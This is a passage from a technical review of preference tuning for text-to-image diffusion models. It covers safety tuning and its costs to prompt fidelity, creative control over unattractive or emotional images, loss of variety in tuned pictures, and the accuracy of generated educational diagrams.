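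Diffusion-DPO lowered SDXL's score on an automated measure of toxicity from 0.31 to 0.19, and Prasad and colleagues' own variant lowered it to 0.12. The variant applies a function called a kernel to DPO's comparison of the preferred and rejected pictures, and adds a term for how closely each picture matches the prompt. It also replaces the KL divergence with a different measure of distance from the base model. These changes increase the computation needed for training by a factor of up to four.

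The fall in toxicity from ordinary Diffusion-DPO is useful evidence that safety pairs can reduce one form of representational harm. However, Prasad and colleagues say their 25,000 test prompts were held out from training, but the benchmark has only about 25,000 prompts in total, so the test may include prompts the generator had already seen. The labels also cover only hate that is visible without reading the prompt, so a generator could do well on this test and still produce stereotypes, such as drawing every nurse as a woman.

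The variant's CLIPScore rose from 0.325 to 0.450 on these prompts, which Prasad and colleagues present as an improvement. The rise is hard to interpret because part of it probably comes from the training term that rewards a match with the prompt, and because it is unclear why a closer match to hate speech should be desirable.

### Different limits for different users

All the methods above apply the same safety limit to everyone, but Lei and colleagues tried to set one for each user. They invented 1,000 users by sampling attributes such as age, gender, religion and health, then asked GPT-4.1-mini which kinds of content each would accept or reject. The choices covered hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking content and propaganda, but not illegal content.

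The same two pictures can then form training pairs with opposite rankings for different users. For a harmful prompt about violence, the harmless picture is preferred if the user rejects violence, and the violent one is preferred if the user accepts it. For a harmless prompt, the harmless picture is always preferred. A small added network feeds a numerical description of the user into the generator alongside the prompt, which makes generation about 6% slower.

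For SDXL, the strictest of five test profiles lowered the inappropriate rate on I2P from 31.2% to 5.1%, and the most permissive lowered it to 18.3%. Lei and colleagues stress that the permissive profile also produced more attractive pictures than the base model, with a predicted aesthetic score of 6.05 against 5.90. However, users who accept harmful content should get at least about as much of it as before, since their training pairs favour it. The drop to 18.3% suggests that some of the strict users' limits affected everyone's pictures.

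GPT-4.1-mini rated 68% of the pictures as respecting the user's limits, compared with 57% for the best alternative, in which a language model rewrote the prompt for each user. The simulated preferences are a weakness. Rastogi and colleagues found that people within a demographic group disagree about harm almost as much as people in general do, so age and religion are poor predictors of what one person wants to see. In Lei and colleagues' own tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, demographic details alone gave a success rate of 38%, while explicit lists of accepted and rejected content gave 51%. Asking users directly would be more accurate and less prone to stereotyping, and Lei and colleagues recommend it for real products.

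### The cost in usefulness

The next table shows the safety gains on I2P alongside some of the changes in usefulness. The rates aren't comparable between rows, partly because SafeDiffusion-R1's rates come from Q16 alone.

| Method and generator | Inappropriate on I2P | Changes in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| AlignGuard, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36% → 11% | CLIPScore 33.5 → 32.3 |
| AlignGuard, SDXL | 31% → 8% | FID 68.9 → 75.2 (worse) |
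| SafeDiffusion-R1, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.9% → 18.1% | GenEval 42.1% → 47.8%, FID 37.4 → 52.3 (worse) |
| SC-DPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 35.5% → 17.1% | ImageReward 0.16 → 0.28, PickScore 20.5 → 20.4 |
| Personalized alignment at its strictest, SDXL | 31.2% → 5.1% | CLIPScore 36.0 → 34.3, aesthetic score 5.90 → 5.51 |

TIFA's questions can reveal losses that FID and CLIPScore miss. In *The Illusion of High Utility*, Yousaf and colleagues compared eight safety methods, and all of them scored between 2% and 21% lower on TIFA than the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID and CLIPScore did not reveal the loss for one method, DES, whose TIFA score fell most on prompts about food, by 13 points.

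Their explanation concerns the text encoder, the network that turns prompts into numbers. Several of the methods, including DES, retrain this encoder so that harmful prompts end up near harmless ones. Harmless prompts then move too. Yousaf and colleagues measured how widely the prompts spread out,

S = average of ‖z_i − z̄‖²,

where z_i is the encoder's output for prompt i and z̄ is the average over all prompts. After DES, the spread was 80% of its original value. They also compared each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after tuning. If "three dogs" moves away from "two dogs" and towards "three cats", the generator may start to confuse them. Within DES, the categories whose prompts lost the most spread or the most neighbours also lost the most TIFA accuracy, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.90.

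Yousaf and colleagues also tested the explanation by intervening, since such correlations could have another cause. They added penalties to DES for shrinking the spread and for changing the similarities between neighbouring prompts. The TIFA score recovered from 71.6 to 75.4, close to the untuned model's 76.3. Harmful prompts and attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 1.0% for plain DES and 67.6% for the untuned model. So safety training can remove most of a generator's ability to draw nudity without making it much worse at colours and counts, at least when the training works through the text encoder.

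Preference tuning usually trains the network that removes noise rather than the text encoder, as in AlignGuard, SC-DPO and SafeDiffusion-R1. If the text encoder doesn't change, the prompt embeddings keep exactly the same spread and neighbours, so changes in these can't explain any loss. Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge that their repair does not directly apply to such methods.

AlignGuard, the only preference-tuning method tested, still lowered the TIFA score of Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 79.1 to 75.9. Most of the text-encoder methods caused larger drops. Liu and colleagues' own test of AlignGuard had also shown a drop in CLIPScore. The pattern across categories differs from that of the text-encoder methods too. AlignGuard did worst on activities, where the score fell from 72.3 to 66.9, while counting improved slightly. One possible cause is that the DPO training loss can fall even when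 the generator gets worse at producing both the harmful and the harmless picture, but no experiment has checked this for AlignGuard.

SafeDiffusion-R1's GenEval results suggest that such losses aren't inevitable. Its score was slightly higher than the base model's, even without GenEval-like prompts in training. Throughout training, GRPO rewards the generator for fitting harmless prompts, which may help preserve its ability to follow prompts.

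### When someone trains the model again

Users of open-weight models often train them further, for example to draw in a particular style. Kim and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Backfires* that this can bring suppressed content back even when every new training picture is harmless. The damage isn't always large, and in the Pokémon run described earlier the two measures of it disagreed. But the person doing the training might never notice the change, because nothing in the training pictures hints at it.

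Tuning with a finite reward suppresses harmful pictures but never removes them entirely. Later training for another purpose changes the same weights and isn't designed to preserve this suppression, so the suppression may weaken.

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to train the safety weights and the new style separately and combine them only when generating pictures. For AlignGuard, Liu and colleagues instead suggest merging the safety weights into the model before release, so that users can't simply delete them. Merging makes deliberate removal harder, but it leaves honest users without the separate safety weights that Kim and colleagues' remedy needs.

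### Old generators, automated judges and few people

These experiments show that preference tuning can greatly reduce flagged pictures on harm-seeking prompts, including prompts unlike those in training. This holds for both DPO and GRPO, and for labels from several sources. The evidence is much weaker for current generators, because the tuned models were Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 and SDXL, all from 2022 or 2023. Prasad and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only to make training pictures. Newer models follow prompts more closely, which could make a harmful request harder to override, and their developers may have removed more harmful material before training.

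All the main safety results come from automated judges. AlignGuard's judges were separate from its training, which makes its large gains more believable. But the preferred images in its training data tend to be cheerful, and Q16 may also rate cheerful images as safer, so neither Q16 nor the training loss would reveal whether tuning had only made every scene more cheerful.

People checked labels for Prasad and colleagues and for Lei and colleagues, but the comparisons of finished images relied on software such as ImageReward and GPT-4.1-mini. A blind comparison on harmless prompts, like the one in which people preferred Diffusion-KTO, would show whether users notice the weaker match between prompt and image that TIFA detects.

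The safety tests also concentrate on prompts that seek harm. For someone who types "a nurse at work", the relevant figure is how often a tuned generator adds nudity or blood that the prompt did not ask for. Before tuning, this probably happens in around 1% of pictures or fewer. Even a large proportional fall would therefore spare users fewer than one picture in a hundred, while a poorer match to the prompt would affect many of the others.

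## Creative work

An image generator should produce what its user asks for, even if most people would find it unpleasant. An anti-war poster may need a frightened face, harsh light and muddy colours. Preference tuning tends to reward the opposite qualities. In several experiments it made generators worse at following such requests, or made their pictures more alike. The size of the effect depended heavily on the reward model and the training method.

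### Requests for unattractive pictures

In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators still follow requests for ugly or disturbing images. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs from MS-COCO and, for each one, randomly drew two to four qualities from a list of 12, which included lighting, colour, detail and emotion. The list came from VisionReward, a reward model that scores these qualities separately, and its labelling guide describes a bad rating for each. A language model then rewrote the caption to ask for those bad ratings. A request for a pizza, for example, might become a request for a blurry, noisy, flat picture of one. Guo and colleagues left out unsafe content, so there was no safety reason for a generator not to follow the request.

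Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. A language model then judged which picture better matched the rewritten caption. The generator succeeded if the judge chose the picture made from that caption, and a tie counted as a failure. Guo and colleagues also used the reward model HPSv3 to measure conventional beauty. The last column of the table shows how far the HPSv3 score fell when the caption was for an unattractive picture, so a larger number means the generator responded more strongly to the request.

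| Generator | Success rate | Fall in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 56.0% | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux (FLUX tuned with DanceGRPO) | 36.3% | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux (FLUX tuned on pairwise comparisons) | 59.7% | 2.8 |
| FLUX Krea (tuned to a narrower taste) | 78.3% | 4.4 |
| SDXL | 71.7% | 4.0 |
| Playground (SDXL family, built for visual appeal) | 58.0% | 4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 70.7% | 5.2 |
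| The same, tuned on GenEval tasks | 72.3% | 4.9 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 68.7% | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana (Google's commercial generator) | 99.0% | 9.4 |

DanceFlux did worst. In nearly two thirds of cases, its picture for the rewritten caption matched no better than its picture for the plain one. Its success rate was 20 points below that of FLUX.1-dev, and Playground's was 14 points below SDXL's. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. The Playground comparison is less direct, though, because Playground's developers did more than tune SDXL on preferences.

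The three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium make a cleaner comparison, since the two tuned ones differ mainly in their reward. The version tuned on PickScore had about six fewer successes in 300 than the untuned one, which could easily be chance (p = 0.57). But its pictures shifted only 2.8 points in the requested direction, compared with 5.2 without tuning. Tuning on GenEval left both measures almost unchanged.

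PrefFlux is evidence that preference tuning doesn't always have this effect, since it succeeded slightly more often than FLUX.1-dev. FLUX Krea did much better than both, but its developers started from a rawer version of FLUX, so it may have had some of that advantage before tuning.

A generator might fail because it cannot produce an ugly picture from pure noise. Guo and colleagues therefore started DanceFlux and FLUX Krea from an unattractive picture that Nano Banana had already made successfully, and gave them the caption that asked for it. Both generators made the picture prettier. DanceFlux raised its HPSv3 score by 3.1 points and FLUX Krea by 2.2. DanceFlux was evidently beautifying a picture that already met the request.

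The captions are a stress test rather than a sample of what artists want. Drawing at random from a labelling guide produces combinations that few people would choose, and an artist who wants blur usually wants a particular kind. The results show how well a generator can follow unusual requests, but not how often a working illustrator would make a request it can't follow.

### Angry faces, damaged film and old paintings

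Guo and colleagues also had reward models score both pictures against the rewritten caption, and checked how often the higher score went to the picture the language model had judged the better match. BLIP and CLIP, which have no preference training, were right 96.5% and 91.3% of the time. PickScore was right 85.1% of the time, ImageReward 76.2%, HPSv2.1 56.5% and HPSv3 only 38.1%, well below the 50% expected by chance. The captions can't have been too hard to interpret, since BLIP and CLIP were so accurate.

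These figures fit the results for the generators. PickScore usually gave the requested picture the higher score, and tuning on it barely changed the success rate. HPSv2.1, the preference reward in the DanceGRPO experiments on FLUX, performed close to chance, and DanceFlux lost the most control. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily run this test on a reward model before tuning.

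Guo and colleagues used a more controlled test for emotions. Nano Banana made a picture of a happy person and then edited it to show anger, fear or sadness, keeping the rest as similar as possible. The reward model scored both versions against a prompt describing the negative emotion. The table shows how often the version that matched the prompt scored higher.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
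| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 gave the happy face the higher score 81% of the time. The editing could partly explain this. Every unhappy picture was made by editing a happy one, so any small flaw the editing introduced would lower the unhappy picture's score. Editing sad faces into happy ones would show whether it did. Flaws are unlikely to explain the whole result, because HPSv2 and ImageReward did much better on the same pictures.

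Tuned generators show a similar bias toward happiness when the prompt mentions the emotion only once. BLIP's score for how well the picture showed anger was 0.51 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.27 for DanceFlux. The score for fear fell from 0.50 to 0.33 and for sadness from 0.48 to 0.36, while the score for happiness rose from 0.50 to 0.61. An illustrator who asked DanceFlux for a grieving widow would often get a calm or even smiling one. PrefFlux again did about as well as FLUX.1-dev, or better.

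HPSv3 gives Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 points, while ordinary pictures from Nano Banana average 12.1. About 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS collection averaged 5.86, which would put human art tenth out of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators. Guo and colleagues argue that the low scores don't come from misinterpreting the paintings, since BLIP matched them to their captions almost perfectly (0.996, against 0.086 with shuffled captions). But BLIP's success shows only that the captions were good, so HPSv3 may still be unable to interpret the paintings.

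Low scores for paintings also matter less for tuning than they seem to, because training compares pictures made from the same prompt. If every Expressionist portrait scores 5 and every glossy photograph scores 12, a prompt for an Expressionist portrait still allows a fair comparison among the portraits it produces. The scores become a problem when a glossy picture that ignores the prompt outscores an Expressionist one that follows it.

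A test on real photographs comes closer to that situation. Guo and colleagues used language models to collect 2,928 photographs whose makers had apparently used blur, extreme exposure or damaged film on purpose. Each photograph got a full caption and a "clean" one that described only the subject. A fast generator, Z-Image Turbo, made a picture from the clean caption, and HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the generated picture against the full caption. On a scale of roughly 0 to 15, the generated picture scored 5.9 points higher than the photograph on average, and 13.2 points higher for photographs in the style of damaged film. With gaps this large, tuning on HPSv3 should push a generator away from the requested style whenever it can produce a clean alternative.

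### Whose taste should decide

Guo and colleagues' argument against a single standard of beauty starts with the fact that a reward model averages the preferences of many people. The averaging can begin before training. Nearly 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, and to qualify they had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time. Dropping the pairs that annotators disagreed on then removes most unconventional taste, which would show up mainly as disagreement. Tuning an image generator with the reward model then pulls every user's pictures towards an average taste that no actual person has.

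Guo and colleagues also worry that someone who asks for images of decay and keeps getting glossy ones may conclude that good pictures look glossy, and change the request. They call this "reversed alignment", because the user adapts to the model. If the glossy pictures then fill the web and influence the next round of ratings, the standard for a good picture becomes narrower. They also borrow the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which people pursue a simple number instead of the richer value it was supposed to track, as they can with step counts and health.

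*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, extends the argument to art history. A reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. New movements typically begin with pictures that current taste rejects, so a generator tuned to current taste will tend not to produce them. This seems right, but rejection is a poor guide to merit, since most of what the Salon turned down remains forgotten. The argument supports letting users get unusual pictures when they ask more than it supports producing them by default.

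The obvious reply is that most people want attractive pictures, and that blur and bad lighting are usually faults. For a prompt that says nothing about style, this seems correct, and Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general taste by default. Their complaint is about explicit requests. Here the reply has little force, because someone who typed "dim and oppressive" has already said that the default is unwanted. Nano Banana also shows that a product can have both. Its ordinary pictures score well on HPSv3, and it carried out 99% of the unattractive requests. (There is no untuned version to compare it with, so it can't show how Google achieved this.)

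Another reply is that the version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on GenEval kept its control. Its success rate rose by 1.6 points, or about five pictures, which is too small a gain to call an improvement. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning itself does not cause the problem. It does not show that tuning on general preferences is harmless, because GenEval includes no judgement of beauty that could conflict with the request. The result suggests that developers should check which reward has more influence when a reward for beauty conflicts with a reward for following the prompt.

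The claim about social effects is the weakest part of the case. On the conference poster for the same paper, Guo and colleagues present prompts for socially critical pictures about war, pollution, censorship and inequality. They report that DanceFlux lost the criticism by making the pictures more polished, while FLUX Krea kept it, and HPSv3 scored DanceFlux higher in all 20 pairs they list. But both generators are tuned, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of tuning from other differences between them. No one followed users over time to see whether their taste or requests changed.

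They recommend letting users set the strength of the general preference, recruiting more varied annotators, and saying openly what the tuning optimises. Adjusting the strength is already feasible with methods such as DRaFT.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, offer a different route, which needs no retraining. The user supplies a picture they like, and a language model that can process images extracts keywords for its style, mood, theme and visual elements. The program then adds the keywords to the prompt's list of numbers:

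P = T(y) + α Proj⊥(T(k)), with α = 0.7,

where y is the prompt, k the keywords and T the text encoder. Proj⊥ keeps only the part of the keywords that is perpendicular to the prompt, so that the borrowed mood interferes less with the requested subject. The method did better than earlier ones in Li and colleagues' own tests, including one with human judges. It could let a user ask for gloom by example, though a base model that resists gloom would presumably resist it here too.

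### Why tuned pictures look alike

Even a user who likes the house style may want to choose among different pictures. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain why tuning removes that choice. Sort the possible pictures for a prompt into K kinds, or modes, such as front views and side views. Let w_k be the share of pictures of kind k and r_k their average reward. Under training that scores each picture on its own, the shares change according to

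dw_k/dt = w_k (r_k − average reward over all kinds).

Kinds of pictures with above-average rewards become more common, and the others become less common. Solving the equation gives w_k(t) ∝ w_k(0) exp(r_k t), so the ratio of any two kinds' shares grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. If front and side views start out equally common and front views score 0.3 higher, front views make up 57% of the pictures at t = 1 and 95% at t = 10. The solution has the same form as the optimum with a KL penalty, with training time t in place of 1/β.

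No one has to dislike side views for them to vanish. A small, steady difference in score is enough.

### Measuring the loss

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call this loss preference mode collapse. Their benchmark for it, DivGenBench, has 800 prompts for each of four kinds of variety.

- Identity: the prompts ask for portraits that differ in age, ethnicity, gender and features. A face-recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers v_i, and the score is the average similarity between all pairs, (v_i · v_j) / (‖v_i‖ ‖v_j‖). Lower is better.
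- Style: the prompts name 27 historical art styles. The score estimates how much of a large collection of real paintings the generated pictures come close to, relative to a sample of real paintings.
- Layout: the prompts ask for two to five objects. The score is 1 minus the average overlap between the objects' positions in different pictures from the same prompt.
- Tone: the prompts ask for various levels of brightness, contrast and saturation. The score adds up the standard deviations of the three.

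Only the layout score measures variety among pictures from one prompt. The other three measure how widely pictures vary across prompts for different things, so they also reflect whether the generator follows prompts, which is arguably the more important ability for creative use. But a wide range doesn't prove that the generator follows prompts, because one that varied its brightness at random would also get a good score for tone.

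Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with four methods, including their own, D2-Align.

| Generator | Identity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone | HPSv2.1 score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 | 0.517 |
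| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 | 0.623 |
| D2-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 | 0.636 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest preference score and lost the most variety. Its range of styles fell by three quarters and its range of tones by more than half. Adding a second reward for how well the picture matches the prompt restored much of this variety. The style score rose from 0.044 to 0.133, and the similarity between faces returned to FLUX.1-dev's level. So the loss of variety depends on the reward as well as the training method.

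Twenty people also compared the generators without knowing which was which, and picked the one that best showed the variety the prompts asked for. For tone, they chose FLUX.1-dev 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose FLUX.1-dev 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. Few tests ask people to compare a generator before and after preference tuning on something that matters to artists, although the people in this one were viewing pictures rather than making them.

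### What it costs to keep variety

D2-Align corrects the reward before tuning the generator. Chen and colleagues noticed that HPSv2.1 gave glossy pictures lower scores when they added "realistic" to the prompt. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they let training find a direction b in the reward model's text numbers. From the prompt's numbers e they form

e₊ = normalise(e + b) and e₋ = normalise(e − b),

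and then score pictures against e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5. In the first stage the generator stays fixed, and training adjusts b to raise the corrected scores of the pictures it already makes. In the second stage b stays fixed and the generator learns from the corrected reward. Presumably this works because the untuned generator's pictures already score well, which leaves less to gain from added gloss.

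The tuned generator was more varied than FLUX.1-dev on all four measures, and its gain in preference score was 58% of Flow-GRPO's. The GenEval score fell slightly, from 0.663 to 0.636. In a second blind comparison, on ordinary prompts, the 20 evaluators chose D2-Align's picture as the best of five 48.2% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Shorter training could explain part of the difference in variety. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO ran for 300 steps, while D2-Align and SRPO, the two methods that mostly kept their variety, tuned the generator for only 20, though the steps are not equivalent. Chen and colleagues ran a fairer test when they put their corrected reward into DanceGRPO and left its other settings alone. The style score rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and the tone score from 0.259 to 0.437, but the HPSv2.1 score dropped from 0.361 to 0.319, not far above the untuned 0.310.

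The lost points may have mattered little to users. Other automated scores, such as ImageReward and PickScore, stayed level or rose slightly, so much of the original gain may have been reward over-optimisation.

DiverseGRPO changes the reward in another way, by giving larger bonuses to less common kinds of picture. For each prompt, a program groups similar pictures and adds a bonus proportional to √(N/n_k), where N is the number of pictures and n_k is the size of the picture's group. Among 12 pictures, three side views would each get a bonus factor of 2, and nine front views would each get 1.15. Liu and colleagues also move the penalty for departing from the base model (the KL penalty) to the first few noise-removal steps, because the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the variety. The usual KL penalty is weakest in those early steps because its formula divides by the amount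 of noise.

With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and PickScore as the reward, the average visual difference between pictures rose 19%, from 0.128 under Flow-GRPO to 0.152. With FLUX, or with HPSv3 as the reward, the gain was about 14%. Automated quality scores were equal or slightly higher, so the extra variety does not appear to have reduced quality, at least as those scores measure it.

It is unclear how much of the original variety this restores, because Liu and colleagues do not list the untuned generators' scores. They also ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty, saying that the penalty slows training, so they compared DiverseGRPO with a baseline that lacked its usual protection against near-identical pictures. A measure of the distance between the tuned and untuned generators' pictures fell from 56 to 43, which suggests that much of the change from tuning remained.

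### Words for ugliness

A prompt can name an unfashionable feature without asking for an ugly picture. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made 5,984 pictures of people from descriptions such as "a woman with narrow lips" or "a man with a hooked nose". They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, which its developers say they trained only on safe-for-work pictures. Half of the pictures came from short descriptions like these and half from longer ones that language models wrote. Sixty women in Britain who use social media rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three ratings for each.

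The raters placed 86.5% of the people in the three lightest of six skin types, and 74% in the age range from 18 to 34. About 22% of the ratings for nudity or sexualisation fell in the upper half of the scale, although none of the prompts Dinkar and colleagues describe asked for sexual content. Friedrich and colleagues found a rate of around 1% for ordinary prompts, but the raters in the Dinkar study were marking anything sexualised, and its prompts were all about bodies and faces.

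Dinkar and colleagues expected image generators to leave out features that people call ugly, even when prompted for them. Some examples fit this expectation, such as women with full lips in response to "narrow lips", but the ratings gave it mixed support. They also claim that negative descriptions produced more sexualised pictures than neutral ones, whatever the person's gender.

The claim that negative descriptions of women produced more sexualised pictures than neutral ones needs checking, because Dinkar and colleagues may have read the signs in their table backwards. They compared the groups with statsmodels, a software package that normally reports the second group's average minus the first's. If their table follows this convention, neutral descriptions produced more sexualised pictures than negative ones. Other surprising results would also reverse. For example, they report that positively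 described women looked more "exaggeratedly ugly" than neutrally described ones, when the table would show that they looked less so. The overall share of sexualised ratings does not depend on how the signs are read.

The study provides little evidence about preference tuning because it has no untuned generator for comparison. Dinkar and colleagues also point to another way developers discourage ugliness. Many guides recommend a negative prompt, a list of things the generator should avoid, and these lists often include "ugly" or "disfigured face". The study did not use negative prompts, but an artist who pastes in a standard list may suppress features that the main prompt requests.

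### Artists and designers at work

Ratings of finished pictures cannot show whether a generator helps people make what they have in mind, so researchers need to give people a task. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared 50 professional artists with 49 laypeople of similar background, all using the same text-to-image system. In one task they tried to reproduce an existing picture, and in the other they tried to make something new and different. The study found that artistic expertise improves what people get out of the system. Because everyone used the same generator, the experiment tested the effect of the user's skill, not preference tuning. Its copying task would suit a test of tuning well, though. If half the artists used a base model and half used its tuned version, any loss of control should produce worse copies, especially when the original is dark, crude or strange.

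*Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025) reports that a gap in visual creativity between humans and AI persists. The researchers asked 27 visual artists and 26 non-artists to imagine pictures based on 12 abstract shapes, and compared the results with pictures from Stable Diffusion models. The ratings covered originality, vividness, liking, aesthetics and curiosity. The study did not compare tuned generators with untuned ones, so the gap could come from any part of how the models work.

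In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026), 17 people, including artists, designers and photographers, did four tasks on the commercial platform OpenArt while thinking aloud. In the two text-to-image tasks, each person followed structured guidance in one and experimented freely in the other. The study compared these two ways of learning a tool and did not vary preference tuning.

Experiments on divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, test more directly whether generators help. *Artly* (2026), a study of AI feedback for digital artists, reports that such experiments found no positive effect of generative AI on participants' creativity, even though participants felt that it had given them inspiration and new perspectives. These experiments concern generative AI as a whole, so the result could be due to a lack of variety after preference tuning, but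 also to the ease of accepting the first decent picture. *Artly* also cites work in which artists felt less engaged and less in control when a generator produced the whole picture at once. Because what participants felt did not match what they produced, user satisfaction may be a misleading measure of how well a tuned generator supports creative work. A generator that returns polished pictures may be pleasant to use and still leave its users with fewer ideas.

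## Educational use

A picture for a lesson has to be correct and suit the pupils' age. Harm classifiers do not check facts, so they would pass an attractive diagram of the heart with a valve missing, even though it could mislead a class. General-preference tuning has no obvious way to prevent such errors either, because few annotators are likely to know what a pulmonary valve looks like.

Even an innocent request can produce unsuitable images. In December 2025, a fourth-grade class in Los Angeles had to write a book report on Pippi Longstocking, then draw a cover or make one with AI. One girl used Adobe Express for Education, which her teacher had provided. Adobe had presented the product's AI as designed to be safe for the classroom. She asked for "long stockings a red headed girl with braids sticking straight out", and according to CalMatters (2026), the program returned images of women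 in lingerie and bikinis. Piedmont Exedra's *AI images scandalized a California elementary school* reports that other parents reproduced similar results and that the state is now pushing for new safeguards.

Abdel Magid and colleagues got sexualised pictures of women from harmless prompts when they searched for high PickScores, so preference tuning is one possible cause. But the training data or a weak filter could equally be the cause, and the news reports do not show which it was.

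### Are the pictures correct?

In 2024, Temsah and colleagues had DALL·E 3 draw 110 pictures of normal hearts and hearts with congenital defects, and 33 health professionals rated them. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, a review of such tests, give the results. The raters judged 80.8% of the pictures anatomically incorrect or fabricated and 78.1% unusable for medical education. The text inside the picture was wrong in 85.2% of cases. (There were 3,630 ratings, which is 33 times 110, so these are presumably shares of ratings.)

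The review covers 15 such tests, and the pictures often looked much better than they were. For corneal transplants, reviewers scored human-made illustrations at 97.1% and those from two AI systems at 29.2% and 37.5%. ChatGPT-4o gave the same AI pictures much higher scores than the human reviewers did. In a test on pictures of the eye, senior ophthalmologists were more critical than junior ones. These results matter for tuning because a developer who wanted accurate diagrams might use a language model or non-expert annotators to supply the reward, and either could reward convincing mistakes.

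DALL·E 3 is now an old model, but *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests newer generators on 1,000 exam-style drawing tasks in ten subjects. Each task has about seven scoring points, such as whether a molecule has exactly eight carbon atoms. GPT-5 marks each picture, using a correct one for reference. Under the strict score, a picture counts only if every point is right and the spelling, logic and readability are close to perfect. This is a hard test because a generator that gets each of seven independent points right 90% of the time would get all seven right only 48% of the time. The relaxed score gives partial credit.

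In *Knowledge Visualization*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote English and Chinese prompts for 900 concepts from high-school textbooks in six subjects. Their benchmark, KVBench, scores each picture by the share of yes-or-no checks it passes. The table compares five generators that both studies tested. The KVBench figures are for short prompts.

| Generator | GenExam, strict | GenExam, relaxed | KVBench, English | KVBench, Chinese |
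|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2% | 93.0% | 34.4% | 51.4% |
| FLUX.2 max | 8.6% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 22.0% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 7.8% | 53.2% | 39.6% | 44.7% |
| FLUX.2 dev | 2.4% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 40.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.0% | 15.9% | 31.1% | 12.2% |

The two benchmarks give very different results. On GenExam, Nano Banana Pro is far ahead of every other model, but on KVBench's English prompts it barely beats Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. This is partly because GenExam's prompts average 75 words and spell out what to draw, while KVBench's short prompts are textbook captions that leave the generator to work out the rest. KVBench also bases its checks on one textbook's picture, so a correct picture with a different design can fail them, and its automated judge agreed with human experts only about 80% of the time. GenExam is probably the better guide to what a generator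 can draw from precise instructions, though a pupil's request will look more like a KVBench prompt.

The results for history conflict in the same way. Nano Banana Pro drew 97.6% of GenExam's history tasks correctly but passed only 32.9% of KVBench's English history checks. GenExam's published percentages imply that only 41 of its 1,000 tasks were in history, so the 97.6% is 40 out of 41.

Accuracy has improved. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 13.1% on GenExam's strict measure, and its successor, GPT-Image-1.5, scored 42.5%. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 1,300 natural-science illustrations, reports that the newer GPT-Image-2 is substantially better at lettering and visual reasoning. The heart study therefore describes current products poorly, though teachers still can't assume that a diagram is right.

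None of these tests was designed to measure preference tuning, but KVBench includes two related FLUX models. FLUX.1-dev passed 33.9% of the English checks, and FLUX Krea, which its developers tuned to a narrower taste, passed 18.2%. Krea did worse in all six subjects, and worst in history (7.7% against 26.3%). The gap is too large to be due to chance. It fits the idea that tuning for looks reduces accuracy, but FLUX.1-dev is not an untuned base model and Krea started from a rawer version of FLUX, so the difference may have other causes. Krea did well, however, on requests for unattractive pictures, so following an artist's instructions and drawing an accurate diagram may be quite separate abilities.

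### What students say and what they learn

*Understanding Students' Acceptance, Trust, and Attitudes towards AI-generated Images for Educational Purposes* (Pyae, 2024) describes a study in which 15 undergraduates in software engineering and information technology ran ten set prompts in ChatGPT, followed by questionnaires and interviews. The students rated the value of learning about generated pictures at 4.7 out of 6 and their overall trust in them at 3.3 out of 5. They complained about misspelt text and unrealistic bodies. The prompts asked for things like a rainforest, a Thai dance and a panda family, where a factual error is hard to spot and matters little. The study measured students' acceptance of the pictures but did not test whether they learned from them.

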